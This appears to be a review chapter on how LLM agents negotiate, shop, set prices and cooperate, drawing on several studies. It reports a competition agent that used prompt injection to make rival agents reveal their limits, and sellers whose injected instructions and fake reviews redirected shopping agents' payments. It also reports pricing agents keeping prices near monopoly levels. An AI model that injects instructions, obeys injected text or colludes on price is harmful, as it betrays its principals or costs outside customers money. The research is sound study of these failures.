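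One of the agents that claimed the most value in the competition was prompted to use prompt injection, which means putting text into a message that the receiving model mistakes for an instruction. This got the other agents to reveal what they were prepared to offer. Whenever one of them then proposed something worse than that, the first agent asked, "how am I supposed to do that?" The agents that revealed their limits failed their own principals, since part of their job was to keep that information private. The competition also ranked agents by the impression they left on the other side, as rated by other agents rather than people, and the first agent came in the bottom 4%.

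Before negotiating, the agent with the best combined results reasoned in writing about its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities. It reached agreement in 81% of negotiations, and Vaccaro and colleagues placed it in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 99th for value created. So a well-prepared agent can bargain hard without losing many deals.

Zhu and colleagues found a similar trade-off, between margin and number of sales, among models that all had the same instructions. As a seller, GPT-4o-mini earned the highest margin per sale but completed few sales, while GPT-3.5 and the two Qwen2.5 models completed many at low margins. GPT-4.1 did well on both, and its total profit was 13 times that of GPT-3.5.

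### Does a better model get a better price?

In Project Deal, Anthropic ran four versions of its employee market at the same time, with the same 69 people and the same belongings for sale. In two versions, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Only the deals from one of the all-Opus markets were real, and the employees learned which market that was after completing a survey. The real market produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

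On average, Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku agents did, and bought it for $2.45 less. Each gap is roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. Some gaps were much larger, as with a broken folding bike that went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did, with the same buyer and seller each time. Anthropic notes that the agents chose their own deals, so part of the average gap may come from Opus finding better opportunities rather than haggling better.

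A price gap only moves money from one colleague to another, but a gap in the number of deals may mean that some worthwhile trades never happen. In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. The extra deals could be trades that would otherwise not have happened, in which case a weaker agent leaves both sides worse off, or they could be trades that Opus agents took from Haiku agents. The four markets together produced 782 deals, an average of about 196, so the real market, where everyone had Opus, did not have unusually many.

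People with weaker agents hardly seemed to notice that their agents were weaker. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, employees rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had produced them, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's.

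This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because with so few people it would have taken at least 20 votes for Opus to rule out chance by the usual standard. The employees may well have had a mild preference for Opus that the survey was too small to detect. But Anthropic showed them the results of all four markets, whereas an ordinary customer who gets $38 for a broken bike will normally never learn about the $65.

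Zhu and colleagues also measured how much money people lose when a weaker model negotiates for them. They took DeepSeek-R1 negotiating with itself as the baseline, then replaced one side with GPT-3.5 or a small Qwen model. Weaker buyers paid 1 to 2% more, and weaker sellers got 7 to 14% less. The comparison included only negotiations that every pairing completed, so these figures reflect agreed prices and leave out missed deals. A seller's profit falls by a larger percentage than the price. If a dealer buys a house for $350,000 and would normally sell it for $400,000, a 7% price cut removes more than half of the profit.

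### Instructions or model

The slides for *Agentic Interactions* report that better models made little difference to the car negotiations. Anthropic found that the choice of model mattered much more than whether a person had asked for aggressive bargaining. Aggressive instructions did not significantly affect the chance of selling an item, the price sellers got or the price buyers paid. Anthropic acknowledges that its result is in some tension with the car study.

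People had much more influence over their agents in the car market than in Project Deal. They wrote the whole strategy themselves and could revise it after every test, whereas Project Deal's prompts came from short interviews conducted by Claude. Having Claude ask the questions probably reduces the differences in machine fluency that the car study was designed to reveal. Anthropic also tested only one feature of the instructions, aggressiveness, so other features may also have mattered.

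Even the finding on aggressiveness is uncertain. Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had also asked for about $26 more on average. The difference in sale prices was no longer significant once Anthropic controlled for asking prices. This correction is right if the aggressive sellers simply had more valuable belongings. But if they asked for more because they were aggressive, it removes some of the effect Anthropic was looking for.

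The negotiation competition ran all its agents on the same model and still found large differences between them, which supports the view that instructions matter. But according to the seminar notes on *Agentic Interactions*, future agents with special training in negotiation are expected to depend less on how a principal words the instructions and more on the main aims behind them.

### The agent that says yes or no

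*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) used a simple game to study how an agent looking after someone's money deals with another agent that asks for it. One agent, the holder, has $100 and is prompted to keep as much as possible, though it may donate or invest some if that seems reasonable. The other, the requester, tries to raise money for a cause without using threats or deception. Each has up to ten turns. Fifteen agents played 1,049 games, in which every agent met every other in both roles.

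Because every agent played every other agent, Sadab and colleagues could separate each side's effect on the outcome. Which agent held the money explained 47% of the variance in the amount transferred, and which agent asked for it explained 2%. Most of the rest was variation between games with the same two agents.

A few unusual agents account for much of this contrast. Three holders gave away almost nothing to anyone, and two others, which Sadab and colleagues had trained, were unusually easy to persuade. Without these five, the shares were 22% and 4%. The contrast also looks starker in variance than in dollars, because variance depends on squared differences. The average transfer differed by $84 between the most and least generous holders and by $25 between the best and worst requesters. The second range is less than a third as wide as the first, so it counts for less than a tenth as much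 in variance.

Changing the appeal had no detectable effect on how much requesters received. They spoke either for one person in need or for a group caught up in a humanitarian crisis. Requesters speaking for one person named an individual in 80% of turns and received about $20 on average, while those speaking for a group did so in 44% of turns and received about $22. This tested only one change to one kind of message, so a cleverer appeal might still work better.

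The outcome often depended on the holder's first reply. Holders gave away everything in 4% of games when their first gift was $5 or less, compared with 80% when it was $25 to $50. Holders that usually refused the opening request lost little. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused only 27% of opening requests, but it kept its gifts small and gave away just 11% of the money overall.

Sadab and colleagues then trained the small open model Qwen3-8B on 8,000 conversations in which the assistant always did the persuading. As a holder, the original model gave away 12% of its money and the trained version 84%. The training examples contained almost no refusals, which may be why the model stopped refusing, but Sadab and colleagues did not test this by training a second version on persuasion data that included refusals. The result should worry a company that trains a model to sell its products and then lets the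 same model approve refunds. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests would not reveal the problem, since nobody in this game asks for anything harmful.

They also trained an even smaller model on replies by two of the holders that never lost. The training cut the share of its money that it gave away from 95% to 1%. A better requester, which took 99% from the untrained model, took only 2% from the trained one.

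However, the game rewards refusal more than most bargaining does. The holder gets nothing in return for its money, and the two balances always add up to $100, so no deal could benefit both sides. In the car market, a seller agent that refused every offer would protect its owner from a bad price but lose any share of the $4,000. The experiment measures how well an agent guards its principal's money, but not how well it judges when to spend it, which a purchasing agent also has to do.

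In one of the consumer negotiations, too, the choice of model mattered more for the side that received the request. The average discount varied by 14.9 percentage points when Zhu and colleagues changed the seller's model and kept GPT-3.5 as the buyer, but by only 2.6 points when they changed the buyer's model and kept GPT-3.5 as the seller. The buyer asked for a reduction from the retail price, so the seller was in much the same position as the agent with the $100. In Project Deal, where people's agents posted both things for sale and things they wanted, a better model was worth about as much to a buyer as to a seller. The advantage of a better model may therefore depend on which side starts out asking for a concession, rather than on which side is selling.

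### Deals the agents should have refused

A deal can also be worse than no deal. If a camera costs a seller $60 and the buyer can pay only $48, a sale at $54 puts the buyer $6 over budget and the seller $6 below cost. If the camera is also worth $48 to the buyer, the two together lose $12 at any price.

Zhu and colleagues tested for this by giving buyers five different budgets, from 20% above the retail price down to 20% below the seller's cost. The table shows how often each model broke the limit it was given, averaged over the five budgets. These models are now old, and the weakest were already outdated when the study appeared.

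| Model | Bought over budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |

Buyers exceeded their budgets only when the budget was below the retail price, so the rates in those cases were higher than these averages. Those are also the cases where overspending does the most harm to the person paying. The model o3 got the best prices overall, both as a buyer and as a seller, but exceeded its budget more often than GPT-4o-mini did.

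Some buyers had the opposite problem and would not walk away. They kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named its final one, until the 30 rounds ran out. Zhu and colleagues call this a deadlock. It was most common with weak buyers on low budgets, who often had no acceptable deal available. When there was no such deal, the only loss was the cost of running the models. A deadlock is worse when the buyer can afford the seller's final price, because both principals lose a deal that would have suited them.

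Some buyer agents with budgets 20% above the retail price paid more than retail. In the conversations that Zhu and colleagues examined, the seller often asked early for the buyer's budget. The buyer disclosed it, despite an instruction not to do so unless necessary, and the seller then raised its price towards that figure.

Buyers with more money also won smaller discounts. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points lower at the highest budget than at the lowest, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that a comfortable budget makes an agent settle early. Part of this gap is automatic, because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price needs a discount to buy within its budget. A fairer test would compare a budget equal to the retail price with one 20% above it, since neither forces the buyer to bargain.

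A principal could respond by giving the agent a spending limit below the real one. The agent would then push for a discount, and if it revealed the limit, the seller would aim for a lower price. But the agent would also have to refuse any price between the two limits, including some that the principal would gladly have paid.

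## What goes wrong in simulated marketplaces?

In simulated marketplaces, agents that shop for customers often choose badly, and agents that set prices for competing sellers often charge more than they could under competition. An agent that makes a bad purchase has failed the customer it acts for. High prices are harder to judge, because they can be what the sellers wanted and still cost customers more than the sellers gain.

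### Scoring a purchase

Bansal and colleagues gave each synthetic customer a request for one to three items and one or two features, such as a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. In a second version of the market, the customers hire contractors. A customer's utility from an order is

U = V · F − P,

where P is the price and V is what it is worth to the customer to have the request met. F is 1 if the order includes every item and the business has every feature, and 0 otherwise. Bansal and colleagues set V at twice the average price of the items.

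Suppose a dish costs $10 on average, so V is $20. If an agent buys it for $9 at a suitable restaurant, its customer gains $11. If the restaurant has no outdoor seating, the customer loses the $9. Forgetting to ask about the seating therefore costs the customer $20, while missing another suitable restaurant that charges $8 costs only $1.

Consumer welfare is the sum of all customers' utilities. It leaves out what the businesses earn, so the wasted $9 counts as a loss even though a restaurant received it.

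Bansal and colleagues wrote every menu, price and list of features, so they could calculate the best possible total. They could also calculate the total for simpler shoppers, such as one who always buys from the cheapest business with the right items and never checks the features. Their larger market had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

When the platform gave each agent the three businesses that best matched the request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total, so they evidently could ask about prices and features and act on the answers. Agents did worse when they had to write their own search queries and work through pages of ten results. Even then, the commercial models beat the shopper who looks only at items and prices.

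### More choice, worse purchases

Longer lists of search results made the agents' purchases worse. When the platform returned 100 businesses instead of three, consumer welfare fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

Most of the models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw, but some of them seem to have picked worse ones from a longer list, even though they could have ignored everything after the third result. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted every business it saw, which did not help either. Bansal and colleagues suggest that talking to more unsuitable businesses gives an agent more text to keep track of and makes a poor offer more likely to arrive first.

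In tests with three businesses, agents strongly favored the offer that arrived first, accepting it 60 to 100% of the time. In most cases, they almost never accepted the third. GPT-4.1 accepted the first offer least often, taking the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third's 13%.

Taking the first offer does no harm if the offers are equally good, but the customer may overpay if prices differ. Suppose three suitable restaurants charge $8, $10 and $12 and reply in random order. An agent that takes the first offer pays $10 on average, while one that waits for all three and chooses the cheapest pays $8. Taking the first offer also changes what sellers compete on, because a restaurant that replies a second sooner may win more orders than one that cuts its prices.

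Some sellers in the experiment tried to manipulate the agents with descriptions that contained fake awards, invented reviews, warnings of food poisoning at rival restaurants, or prompt injections telling them to choose the business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to the manipulative seller when its description contained a prompt injection, and fake awards and reviews also worked on the small models. These results count payments rather than utility, so they don't show how much customers lost. If the manipulative restaurant happened to suit the customer, its honest rivals lost more than the customer did.

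Bansal and colleagues attribute the lost welfare to agents' mistakes rather than to misaligned incentives. This fits the setting, which gives a customer's agent no reason to prefer a bad restaurant. All of these models are more than a year old, so the size of the losses is weak evidence of how current models would perform.

### What catches a shopping agent's eye

Most customers today buy from a web page of products rather than from sellers that answer questions. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that shows eight products in two rows of four. They told each agent to choose a good product, such as a stapler or a washing machine, for someone with no particular requirements.

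The researchers shuffled the products and randomly changed their prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and tags. Since the positions were random, a product that sold better in the top row must have done so because of its position. From about 3,800 to 3,950 choices per model, they estimated how much each feature mattered. The table gives each estimate as the amount a seller could add to the price after gaining that feature and still sell just as often.

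| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Twice as many reviews | +19% | +37% | +17% |
| "Sponsored" tag | −8% | −14% | −11% |

Claude Sonnet 4 was about as likely to choose a $20 mouse pad in the top row as the same mouse pad for $9.40 in the bottom row. The researchers usually changed prices by no more than about a third, so the largest figures are extrapolated beyond most of the data. Position also had a large direct effect on sales. If it made no difference, an agent would choose each of eight identical products 12.5% of the time. Claude chose a product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and roughly five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row.

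The models' choices also favoured different columns. GPT-4.1 tended to choose products from the first column, which Claude largely passed over. A shop therefore can't rely on one top position for its best product, because the best position depends on which agent is shopping.

The customers had no stated preferences, so it is hard to say how much of this harmed them. On a real shopping site the top row often holds good products, and people favour it too. But some tests had a right answer. When the listings were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheaper one about 9% of the time.

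Agents responded better to instructions about what the customer wanted than to instructions about what to ignore. Telling them not to be influenced by position made no significant difference for Claude and GPT-4.1, and only weakened position's effect on Gemini. When Allouah and colleagues added that price was the priority, all three became far more sensitive to price and the "Overall Pick" tag lost nearly all its value, though a preference for certain positions remained.

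The agents chose from a screenshot, but they showed the same kinds of bias when they read a plain text list. This seems to conflict with *Magentic Marketplace*, where GPT-4.1 and the other leading models showed little preference for businesses listed first. Agents there talked to the sellers before buying, so the order of the offers may have influenced their choices the way the order of listings does on a page.

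### Rewritten titles and replaced models

A seller can exploit these habits without lying. Allouah and colleagues picked one product in each category and gave a GPT-4.1 agent working for the seller the product's details and sales figures for its competitors. The agent, which was not allowed to invent features, rewrote the product's title. For a desk pad, it added the word "large" and moved "non-slip" and "waterproof" towards the front.

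The rewritten title raised the desk pad's share of GPT-4.1's purchases by 21.8 percentage points, of Claude's by 5.3 and of Gemini's by a statistically insignificant 2.0. Across all eight categories, a single rewrite raised a product's share by an average of 5.6 points with GPT-4.1, 4.8 with Gemini and 2.7 with Claude. Only a quarter of the rewrites made a clear difference, and they account for most of the average gain. In each category, just one seller rewrote its title, and it took share from the other seven, so the experiment can't show how much of the advantage would remain if all eight did.

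Demand also shifted when sellers had changed nothing. While Allouah and colleagues were writing up their results, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The preview was slightly less likely to choose products in the top row, whereas the release was more likely to choose them. One Fitbit watch's share fell by 25 percentage points, and different products became the best-selling office lamp and toilet paper. If an agent stops choosing a company's product after such an update, the company may have no way of finding out why, and its customers may not notice the change.

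### When the sellers get along too well

Customers also lose if sellers stop competing on price. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' recent prices and its own sales and profits, and it could leave notes for itself. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion, explaining how demand worked or revealing that the rival was a computer program. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

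If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, firm i sells

q_i = 100 · e^((2 − p_i)/0.25) / (1 + e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25))

units. One can picture 100 potential customers, each of whom buys from firm 1, buys from firm 2 or buys nothing. The 1 in the denominator stands for buying nothing. A unit costs 1 to produce.

The competitive price is the one at which neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing its own price. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, works it out from the condition

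p = 1 + 0.25 / (1 − s),

where s is the fraction of customers who buy from each firm. The solution is about 1.47. A monopolist who owned both firms would replace s with 2s, because a customer who switches from one of its products to the other is not lost. The monopoly price is about 1.92.

Between these two prices, the firms face a social dilemma. Each firm earns about 34 per round if both charge 1.92, and about 22 if both charge 1.47. If one firm cuts its price from 1.92 to 1.70 and the other stays at 1.92, the first earns 41 and the second earns 22.

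Fish and colleagues compared two prompts that differed only in their last few lines. In one, they repeated that profit was the goal and warned against actions that would undermine it. In the other, they encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and pointed out that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales. They ran each version 21 times.

Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. The average price was 1.69 under the prompt that mentioned undercutting. Prices were higher under the profit prompt, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits came close to a monopolist's. Agents with the profit prompt also answered "yes" every time they were asked whether a lower price would sell more, so the hint about undercutting did not tell the agents anything new.

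The result has partly held up with other models. GPT-5.2 under the profit prompt charged 1.79 on average, about two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found weaker effects. Prices exceeded the competitive level in 76% of runs with the profit prompt and in 29% with the undercutting prompt, and the average price with the undercutting prompt was slightly below that level. Among the remedies Garra tried, a hidden financial penalty lowered prices more than a warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market.

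A shopkeeper could not rely on asking ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers. When Fish and colleagues asked, it replied that it would not and that collusion was illegal in many places.

### Fear of a price war

Fish and colleagues searched the agents' written plans for reasons why an agent prompted to seek profit would pass up a chance to undercut a rival. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and nearly all of those were about avoiding one. About 60% came from agents with the profit prompt.

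Written plans can be a poor guide to what a model does, so the researchers tested whether the plans affected the agents' prices. They returned to an early round of a finished run, replaced the agent's notes with a plan such as "Avoid drastic price drops to prevent the risk of an unhealthy price war", and asked for a price again. The new price was on average 0.039 higher than the agent's original price. Plans to undercut lowered the price by 0.038. Erasing the notes cannot alone explain these results, because the researchers did so in both tests and the prices moved in opposite directions.

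This is good evidence that fear of a price war can raise prices, but the effect is small. The gap between the competitive and monopoly prices is 0.45, more than ten times the size of the effect, and only about one sentence in 370 mentioned a price war. The implanted plan also had less effect on agents with the profit prompt, whose prices were the highest. Fish and colleagues take this to mean that these agents were already avoiding price wars without writing about them. That is possible, but the agents may have had another reason to keep prices high.

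When Fish and colleagues added to the undercutting prompt that earlier profit is always better than later profit, the average price stayed at 1.69 and the agents wrote about price wars more often. In theory, this instruction should have lowered prices, because a firm that cares less about the future should worry less about retaliation.

### Markets with different models

Real competitors may well buy their pricing software from different companies. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) put four sellers in a similar market and gave them cheap models from four developers, with reasoning switched off or set to a minimum. With four firms, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The table shows average results over the last 50 of 200 rounds, with 20 runs per market. On the profit scale, 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the joint-monopoly level. On the customer scale,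 which measures how well customers do, 1 is the competitive level and 0 is the monopoly level.

| Sellers | Average price | Profit | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Four Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 0.72 | −0.19 |
| Four DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Four GPT-5 Nano | 2.62 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
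| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.94 |

GPT-5 Nano mostly set prices so high that many customers bought nothing, so its low profits were not a sign of fierce competition. Sellers and customers both did worse than they would have under a monopoly. Something similar happened in four of the Gemini runs, where all the firms set a price of 3.00 at the start and kept it. Each firm earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition, yet the agents described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

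Mixing models did not reliably protect customers from high prices. Gemini sellers always opened at 3.00 and Claude sellers at 2.50. Both lowered their prices for about 30 rounds, then nearly stopped changing them. Markets with two Gemini sellers tended to settle at high prices, whichever model the other seller used. With one seller of each model, prices ended up near the competitive level. Lee ran seven kinds of mixed market, and with that many comparisons, the apparent effect of any particular mixture could be due to chance.

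The sellers that kept the price up earned less than the rivals that undercut them. When two Gemini agents shared a market with two DeepSeek agents, the Gemini agents charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek agents 1.79. On the profit scale, DeepSeek's firms scored 0.87 and Gemini's 0.59. Economists see the same pattern in price leadership, in which one firm holds up the price and its rivals sell more by charging slightly less.

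### Who pays for the sellers' success

The four Claude agents made most of the profit available to their principals, and none of them undercut the others for long. Such restraint would have looked like a success among fishermen sharing a lake, but these sellers' profit came from customers outside the group.

The customers also lose more than the sellers gain. In Lee's market, moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price costs customers 66 per 100 potential buyers in each round, while the four firms together gain 48. Nobody receives the other 18, which is lost because fewer people buy. At the competitive price 98 of the 100 buy something, but at the monopoly price only 76 do, although most of the others would have paid more than the product cost to make. So even someone who cares equally about sellers and customers should want these agents to cooperate less.

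Sellers can also lose money when buyers' agents bid low. Fish and colleagues had pairs of agents bid against each other for an item that was worth the same to both. If the bidders compete, they bid the full value and earn nothing. Agents whose prompt mentioned that lower bids mean lower payments often bid well below the value, and each earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value per auction. When the prompt mentioned that higher bids win more often, each agent earned an average of 0.6%. The first wording benefited the bidders' principals at the auctioneer's expense.

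When a buyer's agent and a seller's agent agree on the price of a used car, both help their principals and take nothing from anyone else, so the problems above are no reason to distrust cooperation between a buyer and a seller.

### Collusion or caution?

High prices alone do not prove even tacit collusion, which involves no agreement. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, argue that a cartel exists only if its members punish cheating. If one firm undercuts the others, they have to cut their own prices enough to make undercutting unprofitable. Without such punishment, the agents may have found a profitable price and tend not to try others.

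Fish and colleagues looked for punishment in the price records. Under the profit prompt, when one firm's price was lower by 1, the other's next price was lower by 0.10 on average, which they call consistent with rewards and punishments. But in this market, a firm that cares only about its current profit would also lower its price after a rival did, by 0.29 to 0.44 for each unit of the rival's cut, according to Tran and Yu. A response of 0.10 therefore does not show that the agents were punishing each other.

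Tran and Yu tested directly whether agents punish price cuts. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price, and compared the rival's next price in the copy with its price in the original. Suppose both firms charge 1.81 and the experimenters force one of them down to 1.63. If the rival then charges 1.63 too, it has matched the cut in full, but if it stays at 1.81, it isn't enforcing the high price.

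Tran and Yu tested nine language-model agents in pricing without giving them extra training or telling them to punish a rival's price cuts. Only GPT-5.2, running under the procedure of Fish and colleagues, did punish them. On average it matched the cuts in full, but only two of its eight sessions produced cartel-like results. Most agents that wrote about price wars never started one. Some agents other than GPT-5.2 seemed to be following a rule of thumb about numbers. Qwen3-8B charged far more than the monopoly price in one currency, but almost exactly the monopoly price when Tran and Yu multiplied all amounts by ten, which doesn't change the best strategy.

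Tran and Yu's training experiments show that profits reveal little about how agents keep prices high. They trained some copies of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against a rival that always copied the agent's last price, and others against a rival that kept undercutting. Two agents from the same kind of training then played each other. Both kinds of pair could keep prices near the monopoly level and earn almost all of the extra profit a cartel would bring. When Tran and Yu forced a price cut, the agents trained against the copying rival did nothing. Those trained against the undercutting rival matched the cut, though only four of nine training runs produced agents that enforced the high price.

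Even the classic evidence of collusion, from older pricing programs that learn by trial and error, is now disputed. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) confirmed that undercutting such a program for one round is usually unprofitable. But the best way to deviate against each program, which the paper also calculated, raised profits by 17.5% on average. The programs kept their prices high because they had never tried these more profitable deviations.

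Agents in Lee's markets seem to avoid undercutting each other more out of caution than because rivals punish it. Once prices had settled, a Gemini agent responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only 22% of the time, and a Claude agent 18%. A firm that drops its price to 1.50 while its three rivals stay at 2.05 raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 per round. If the rivals seldom respond, it could keep much of that gain for a long time.

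Customers pay the same high price whether the sellers' agents punish undercutting or simply never try it. The difference should matter to the sellers' principals, because an agent that passes up a profitable price cut that nobody would punish is serving its firm badly. It resembles the agents that cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma out of habit, except that here the habit costs outsiders money. Prices kept high by habit could collapse when one seller buys a better agent. If the agents do punish undercutting, a better agent would have good reason to keep its price high.

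## Which changes to the rules restore cooperation?

Agents may defect because they can't work out how to cooperate or because the rules reward defection. An experimenter can separate these explanations by changing the rules and keeping the same models. If the models then cooperate, inability can't fully explain why they defected before. *CoopEval* was the first study to compare several such changes using the same models and games. It tested six models in four social dilemmas, first without a mechanism and then under four mechanisms. Each mechanism adds to the rules but leaves players free to act as before and creates no extra points.

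### Four dilemmas without help

In the prisoner's dilemma in *CoopEval*, as in the earlier worked example, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. In the public goods game, each of three players either keeps a point or puts it into a pot that grows by half.

In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players earn that number. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number earns that number plus 2, and the other earns the lower number minus 2. If both name 5, each gets 5, but a player who switches to 4 gets 6. The same reasoning for undercutting the other player applies at 4 and at 3, so it leads both players to name 2.

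In the trust game, an investor decides whether to hand over more money while a manager decides whether to share the returns. They get 10 points each if both cooperate and 4 each if neither does. If the investor hands over the money and the manager keeps everything, the manager gets 20 and the investor gets nothing.

The prompt told agents to maximise their own points. In single games without a mechanism, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning) defected almost every time. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half of the time, but only about 20% in the public goods game. The five models that defected were following their instructions, so their poor joint results were failures of cooperation.

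### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Repeating a game lets players respond to what their partner did in earlier rounds. In *CoopEval*, there was an 80% chance of another round after each one, for an average of five rounds. Two agents that always cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma can expect 10 points each. If one of them instead defects from the first round on, and its partner responds by defecting in every later round, the first defector gets 3 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 7. Against such a partner, cooperating earns more than defecting whenever the chance of another round is above 50%.

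Under the reputation mechanism, agents meet new partners each round but can see how each partner behaved in its last three rounds. An agent that defects now can lose the cooperation of future partners. A fuller version also shows how the partner's earlier partners had behaved, which should help an agent distinguish a partner that defected against a cooperator from one that defected to punish a defector.

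A mediator is a third party that can choose a player's move on its behalf. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, delegating earns 2 and defecting independently earns 1. If the other player acts independently, delegating earns the same as defecting. An agent therefore never does worse by delegating than by defecting. A mediator that also cooperated for a lone delegator would leave that player open to exploitation.

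A contract changes the payoffs through payments between the players. Suppose both sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other player 2 points. The prisoner's dilemma then looks like this, with the row agent's payoff first:

| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Agent defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

A defector facing a cooperator still wins 3 points but gives 2 of them to the cooperator. If both defect, the two payments cancel out. Cooperating now earns 2 points and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does. Any payment above 1 point would make cooperation the better choice.

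The agents had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each proposed one, all of them voted, and the program used a proposal with the most approvals. A contract took effect only if everyone then signed it.

In an equilibrium, no player gains by changing only its own choice. The researchers also proved that if another combination of actions would be better for every player than an equilibrium of the original game, each of the four mechanisms can support those better payoffs in a new equilibrium. For repetition and reputation, this requires a high enough chance of further rounds, and the proof for reputation uses the fuller, unlimited records. This result does not guarantee that agents will find the better equilibrium, and it is still an equilibrium for everyone to defect and reject any contract.

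### Contracts and mediators worked best

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved, calculated from the average payoffs in *CoopEval*. Agents would score 0% if everyone defected and 100% if everyone cooperated. The last column shows the average after a simulation in which models with higher payoffs become more common.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
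|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% | – |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% | 100% |

The models could cooperate when doing so raised their own payoff, and they didn't need to become kinder to do it. The researchers had GPT-5.2, one of the six models, classify the agents' written reasoning. By this classification, the agents mostly justified their choices by their own payoff and by what they expected rational players to do.

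The shortfall in cooperation is still partly due to the agents' lack of ability. Repeating the game did much less to raise cooperation when partners changed, even though, under the theorem, reputation can also support cooperation. Agents cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history. They also did worse with the fuller records, which should have helped them judge each other more fairly. In the prisoner's dilemma, the simpler reputation system worked better when the chance of another round was 70% than when it was 90%, although a higher chance gives agents more reason to cooperate.

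Early defections may have made this worse. In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, every model except the two Gemini models defected in at least half of its first rounds under the reputation rule. Their next partners then saw those defections, and agents defected 80 to 100% of the time against a partner that had just defected.

Mediation and contracts require less of most agents, because one good proposal can serve the whole group. In the public goods game, 94% of proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection, no matter what the other agents did. But GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even to a well-designed mediator, which helps explain why contracts worked better than mediation in mixed groups.

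Contracts were the least effective mechanism in a stag hunt, though, where two players do best by hunting together and neither gains by deserting a partner who sticks to the plan. Contracts raised the average payoff from 3.7 to 4.3 out of 5, while every other mechanism raised it to at least 4.7. When there is no temptation to defect, a system of payments may only confuse weaker models.

### Why selection helped this time

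In the simulations of imitation described earlier, copying successful users often made everyone worse off. The simulation in *CoopEval* also let models spread when they earned more than average. Without a mechanism, this lowered the score from 7% to 2%, as the more cooperative GPT-4o disappeared. Under repetition, mediation and contracts, it raised the score to almost 100%, because defectors no longer earned more and copying the highest-earning model favoured cooperation.

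Under repetition, the public goods score rose from 33% to 99% because the mix of models changed, although each model's behaviour stayed the same. Much of the earlier failure must therefore have come from groups in which some members cooperated and others didn't. However, the simulation included only these six models, and none had been built to exploit the mechanisms.

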